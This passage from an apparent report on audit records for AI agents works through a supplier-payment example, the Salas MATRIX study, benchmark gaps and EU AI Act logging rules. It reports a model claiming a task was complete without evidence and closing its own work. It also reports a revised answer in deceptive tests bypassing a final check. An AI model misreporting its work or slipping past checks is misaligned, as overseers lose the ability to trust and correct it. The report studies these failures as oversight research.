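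The survey's descriptions of existing agent-tracing systems mention no such protection. Whoever runs the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log. This risk is acceptable when developers are debugging their own system, but not when an outsider has to rely on a record that the company had reason to alter.

A protected log can still be wrong or incomplete. If a clerk entered Northgate's notice late, the chain would still show a valid entry for 12 June. Protecting a judgement that the letter supports the payment doesn't make the judgement correct. The signed claims that commit-time authorization collects help because each comes from the service responsible for the relevant approval or record, not from the agent.

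### The Northgate audit record

In PROV's terms, the record of the payment might look like this:

| Entry | Date | Activity | Used | Generated | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 January | Record account details | Northgate's supplier form | Register entry p | Clerk |
| 2 | 2 March | Check signature and record letter | Bank letter of 26 February | Fact q | Clerk |
| 3 | 5 June | Match records | Invoice, p, q | Match m | Matching software |
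| 4 | 8 June | Search | Northgate's identifier | Copies of p, q and m, with dates | AI agent |
| 5 | 8 June | Decide | Those copies and the payment rules | Request to pay $1,000 into account 41, citing p | AI agent |
| 6 | 8 June | Approve | The request and Northgate's record | Approval | Manager |
| 7 | 10 June | Check and pay | The request, the approval, q and m | Bank's record of the transfer | Payment software |
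| 8 | 12 June | Record notice | Notice from Northgate | Fact c and a corrected end date for q | Clerk |

Entries 4 and 5 show that the agent had three facts available and no sign of a change. An as-of query for 10 June, using only what was on record that day, returns account 41 based on the letter. The payment rules in force at the time accepted signed bank letters up to 180 days old, and this one had been on record for 100 days. The links from the notice lead to the completed payment, the conclusion that the invoice was settled, and the scheduled July payment.

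The auditor can therefore conclude that the payment had an authorised basis in the company's records and followed its rules, even though it went to the wrong account. The company should shorten the 180-day limit. It should also correct the agent, which cited an expired entry and, in the reruns, often paid based on that entry alone. Until the agent is corrected, the software's check of valid times has to catch this error.

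The record doesn't show when the notice first reached the company, so the auditor can't rule out a clerical delay. It also doesn't show whether the letter influenced the model on 8 June.

The verdict would be different if entry 4 had shown only the register entry and the match. The payment would have been the same, and the company's files would still have held a valid letter, but the agent would have acted on an expired fact, having retrieved no better evidence. An auditor with only the bank statement and the company's current records could not tell the two cases apart.

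### "Correct Is Not Governed"

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested this difference between a correct result and a properly supported one. Work counts as governed if an inspector can establish which authority and facts each decision was based on, what evidence shows that each task is complete, and which work a later change affected. Salas built MATRIX, a system that keeps six kinds of record in an append-only log: authorities, facts, decisions, tasks, receipts (evidence that a task is complete) and verdicts on whether the work can close.

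In MATRIX, a language model reads the documents, proposes decisions and does the work, while ordinary software enforces the procedure:

1. The model selects the records that it thinks govern a decision. The software checks that they came from the recorded search, but not whether the model chose well.
2. The software issues a task once its stated conditions hold.
3. It compares the receipt with the task's definition of done. If evidence is missing, it keeps the failed attempt on record and asks for a limited number of retries, then refers the task to a person.
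4. If a rule or fact changes, it follows the stored links, marks the dependent work as stale and reissues only that work.

The main test of decisions had five scenarios and 13 institutional records, including drafts, expired waivers and research notes. A small model, Phi-4, worked through each scenario three times. Without searching, it chose the expected action in 3 of 15 runs. The other methods gave these results:

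| Method | Expected action | Runs citing a record that didn't govern | Runs that met every criterion | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval | 15 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Governed, if the model signals a need | 15 | 0 | 15 | 36 |
| Always governed | 15 | 2 | 13 | 41 |

A test that checked only actions would have given all three methods a perfect score. Direct retrieval's six faulty runs all came from two scenarios in which no record governed the decision. In one, a harmless change of visual theme, the model cited a public-brand standard and an exception for internal tools. In the other, an unresolved biometric proposal, it cited a research note. The model cited the governing policy correctly whenever there was one, so its only errors were citing records when it should have cited none.

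The score in the middle row is perfect partly because the model signalled no need for a search in the three theme runs, so it had no irrelevant records to cite. The method that always searched is the fairer comparison, and it still made fewer errors than direct retrieval, though it used more model calls. Salas acknowledges that a separate citation check might close the gap without the rest of MATRIX.

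Other tests used a fictional company taking on a new vendor, with three runs each:

- Before any work began, the model's plan left out a reference to a fact it needed. MATRIX rejected the plan, named the omission and accepted a corrected version. Without MATRIX, the omission remained. Both routes reached the same business result.
- The model claimed to have completed six tasks, but one claim lacked the required evidence. Without MATRIX, it accepted its own claim and closed the work in all three runs, even though it had reviewed its plan beforehand. MATRIX kept the task open. When a further test allowed a retry, MATRIX verified the new evidence and then closed the work.
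- A privacy rule changed after the model had finished the six tasks, and the change affected one of them. MATRIX repeated 3 tasks across the three runs, while a cautious system without dependency records repeated all 18. Both ended up in line with the new rule.

The sixfold saving follows from the test's design, in which one task in six depended on the rule. Salas also supplied the change and the dependencies, so the test doesn't show that MATRIX would detect a change or have the right dependencies in a real company.

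A test that combined these controls produced mixed results. The history was about 6,160 tokens long, which exceeded the 4,096-token limit, so the model without MATRIX had to work from a summary. MATRIX completed the whole procedure in all three runs. The model without it never did, because it had no independent check of its claim to have completed one of the tasks, but both identified the current state correctly every time. An earlier experiment had favoured stored records much more strongly. With a history of 25,254 tokens, a model recovered every detail of a correction in 40 of 40 runs from a targeted query of the records, compared with 0 to 7 of 40 from summaries. Rewriting the query's results as prose worked just as well, so the benefit came from retrieving the right facts and not from their format. Later tests did not reproduce a reliable advantage in accuracy.

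The work ends with a test of a completeness rule on Salas's own scenarios. The rule blocks a decision when a required kind of source is missing. Phi-4 never asked for help in the 12 runs with a missing source, and the rule stopped all 12. The rule stopped none of the 120 runs with complete sources, but Salas added those runs after seeing the first result, and they repeat only 12 cases.

The rule then failed on new material. Separate AI sessions, without access to the rule, assembled 30 packets of documents and judged which were complete. The rule blocked all 30, of which 23 were incomplete and 7 were complete, so its accuracy was 77%. After repairs, the rule blocked all 20 incomplete packets in a set of 40, but let through only 3 of the 20 complete ones.

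This failure matters more than the earlier successes to a company that plans to write such rules, because software can perfectly enforce a wrong requirement. If the company required bank letters to follow a particular format, the software might reject every valid letter from a bank that uses a different one.

The tests are also small. Salas wrote the scenarios, the rules and the software. Repeating a scenario three times shows only that the output is stable, and totals such as "60 of 60 checks passed" show that the code followed its own specification. A separate experimental part of MATRIX closed two of three deliberately deceptive tasks because a revised answer from the model bypassed the final check. Salas fixed the fault, which did not affect the main tests. Nobody measured how long people would need to review the records.

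### What systems and benchmarks leave out

MATRIX is unusual because it covers decisions, tasks and later changes together. The survey found that most systems cover only one or two parts of the problem. Tools that check citations mostly don't cover actions or memory, and tools that control actions often don't check whether the evidence supports a claim.

Benchmarks have the same gaps. None of the 25 entries in the survey's catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence through memory and action to recovery. Retrieval tests label the evidence but include no tool calls, while the two memory tests don't check whether an item has a known source or is still valid. No entry scores whether an agent can use its records to repair a mistake, for example by withdrawing a stale memory or reversing a change.

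There is also no agreed way to measure the quality of an audit record. A tester can tell what a log omits only in a controlled run where other software records everything. Even then, two careful people may draw different graphs of what a decision depended on. One might say that the payment to Northgate depended on the register entry, because the agent cited it, while the other might say that it didn't, because removing the entry changed nothing. The survey suggests scoring each link separately, giving disputed links less weight, and reporting how often the human judges agreed.

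Checking dates is easier because it needs no outside answer. Software can search a log for decisions that used a fact after it expired or was withdrawn, and count them. In the Northgate record, this check would flag the citation of the register entry.

The survey's conclusions are also limited because it covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, and its authors coded them without an independent second coder.

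### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially;
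- monitoring the system after it goes on the market;
- monitoring its operation by the organisations that use it.

The Act has more specific rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

These duties don't apply yet. A European Union regulation of 8 July 2026 changed their start dates to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that pays suppliers probably falls under neither annex, so the Northgate company would keep these records for its own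 benefit.

Article 12 also doesn't require a record of which facts a decision relied on or protection against later changes to the log, and the auditor needs both. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough even to comply with the article. The paper attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs don't capture. By that standard, the log for the Northgate payment would need to record what the manager looked at before approving it, as well as the approval.

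### Storage, erasure and review

Detailed records take up little storage when an agent works with text. Suppose each payment involves 30 model calls, each with 50,000 tokens of context, or about 200 kilobytes of text. That is 6 megabytes per payment and 36 gigabytes for 6,000 payments a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. Storing each document once and referring to it by its hash would reduce this. Storage is a more serious concern for agents that process video or sensor data, but PROV-AGENT allows the record to point to large files kept elsewhere.

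Privacy is a harder problem, because the log may contain personal details, passwords and confidential documents. The longer the company keeps it, the more a thief could learn from it. The AI Act leaves the EU's data protection law in force, including people's right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise, according to RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*. For some systems, the EU's AI Office can also order a company to retain data needed for an investigation.

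Deleting an entry from an append-only log breaks the chain, but the company can still erase personal data if it keeps that data in a separate store and puts only a hash in the log. If Northgate were a sole trader who asked for erasure, and no exception applied, the company could delete the letter and leave the chain intact. The hash should also cover a long random number, which the company deletes with the letter. Otherwise, somebody could recover a short account number by hashing every possibility.

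After the deletion, an auditor could still see that the company had recorded a letter on 2 March and that the payment relied on it, but nobody could check whether the letter gave account 41. The survey describes this as a conflict between keeping less data and proving that the data is unaltered, because the deleted material may be what an auditor needs. The company therefore has to decide in advance how long a payment might remain in dispute, and delete the details after that.

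Auditors can use such records without reading most of them, which answers the last objection, that nobody will read them. A year of payments at 30 model calls each produces 180,000 prompts and responses, which would take a person 3,000 hours to read at one minute each. But the auditor of the Northgate payment needed only eight entries, which a query could find from the payment's identifier. Software can also check every payment for expired facts, missing approvals and sources without authority, and send auditors only the exceptions.

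That works only if the checks are reasonably precise. A rule like Salas's completeness check, which blocked every complete packet in its first test on new material, would send almost everything to people. Automatic checks also find only the faults somebody thought to look for, so the auditor should read a random sample of payments too. If 1% of payments have an unforeseen fault, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.
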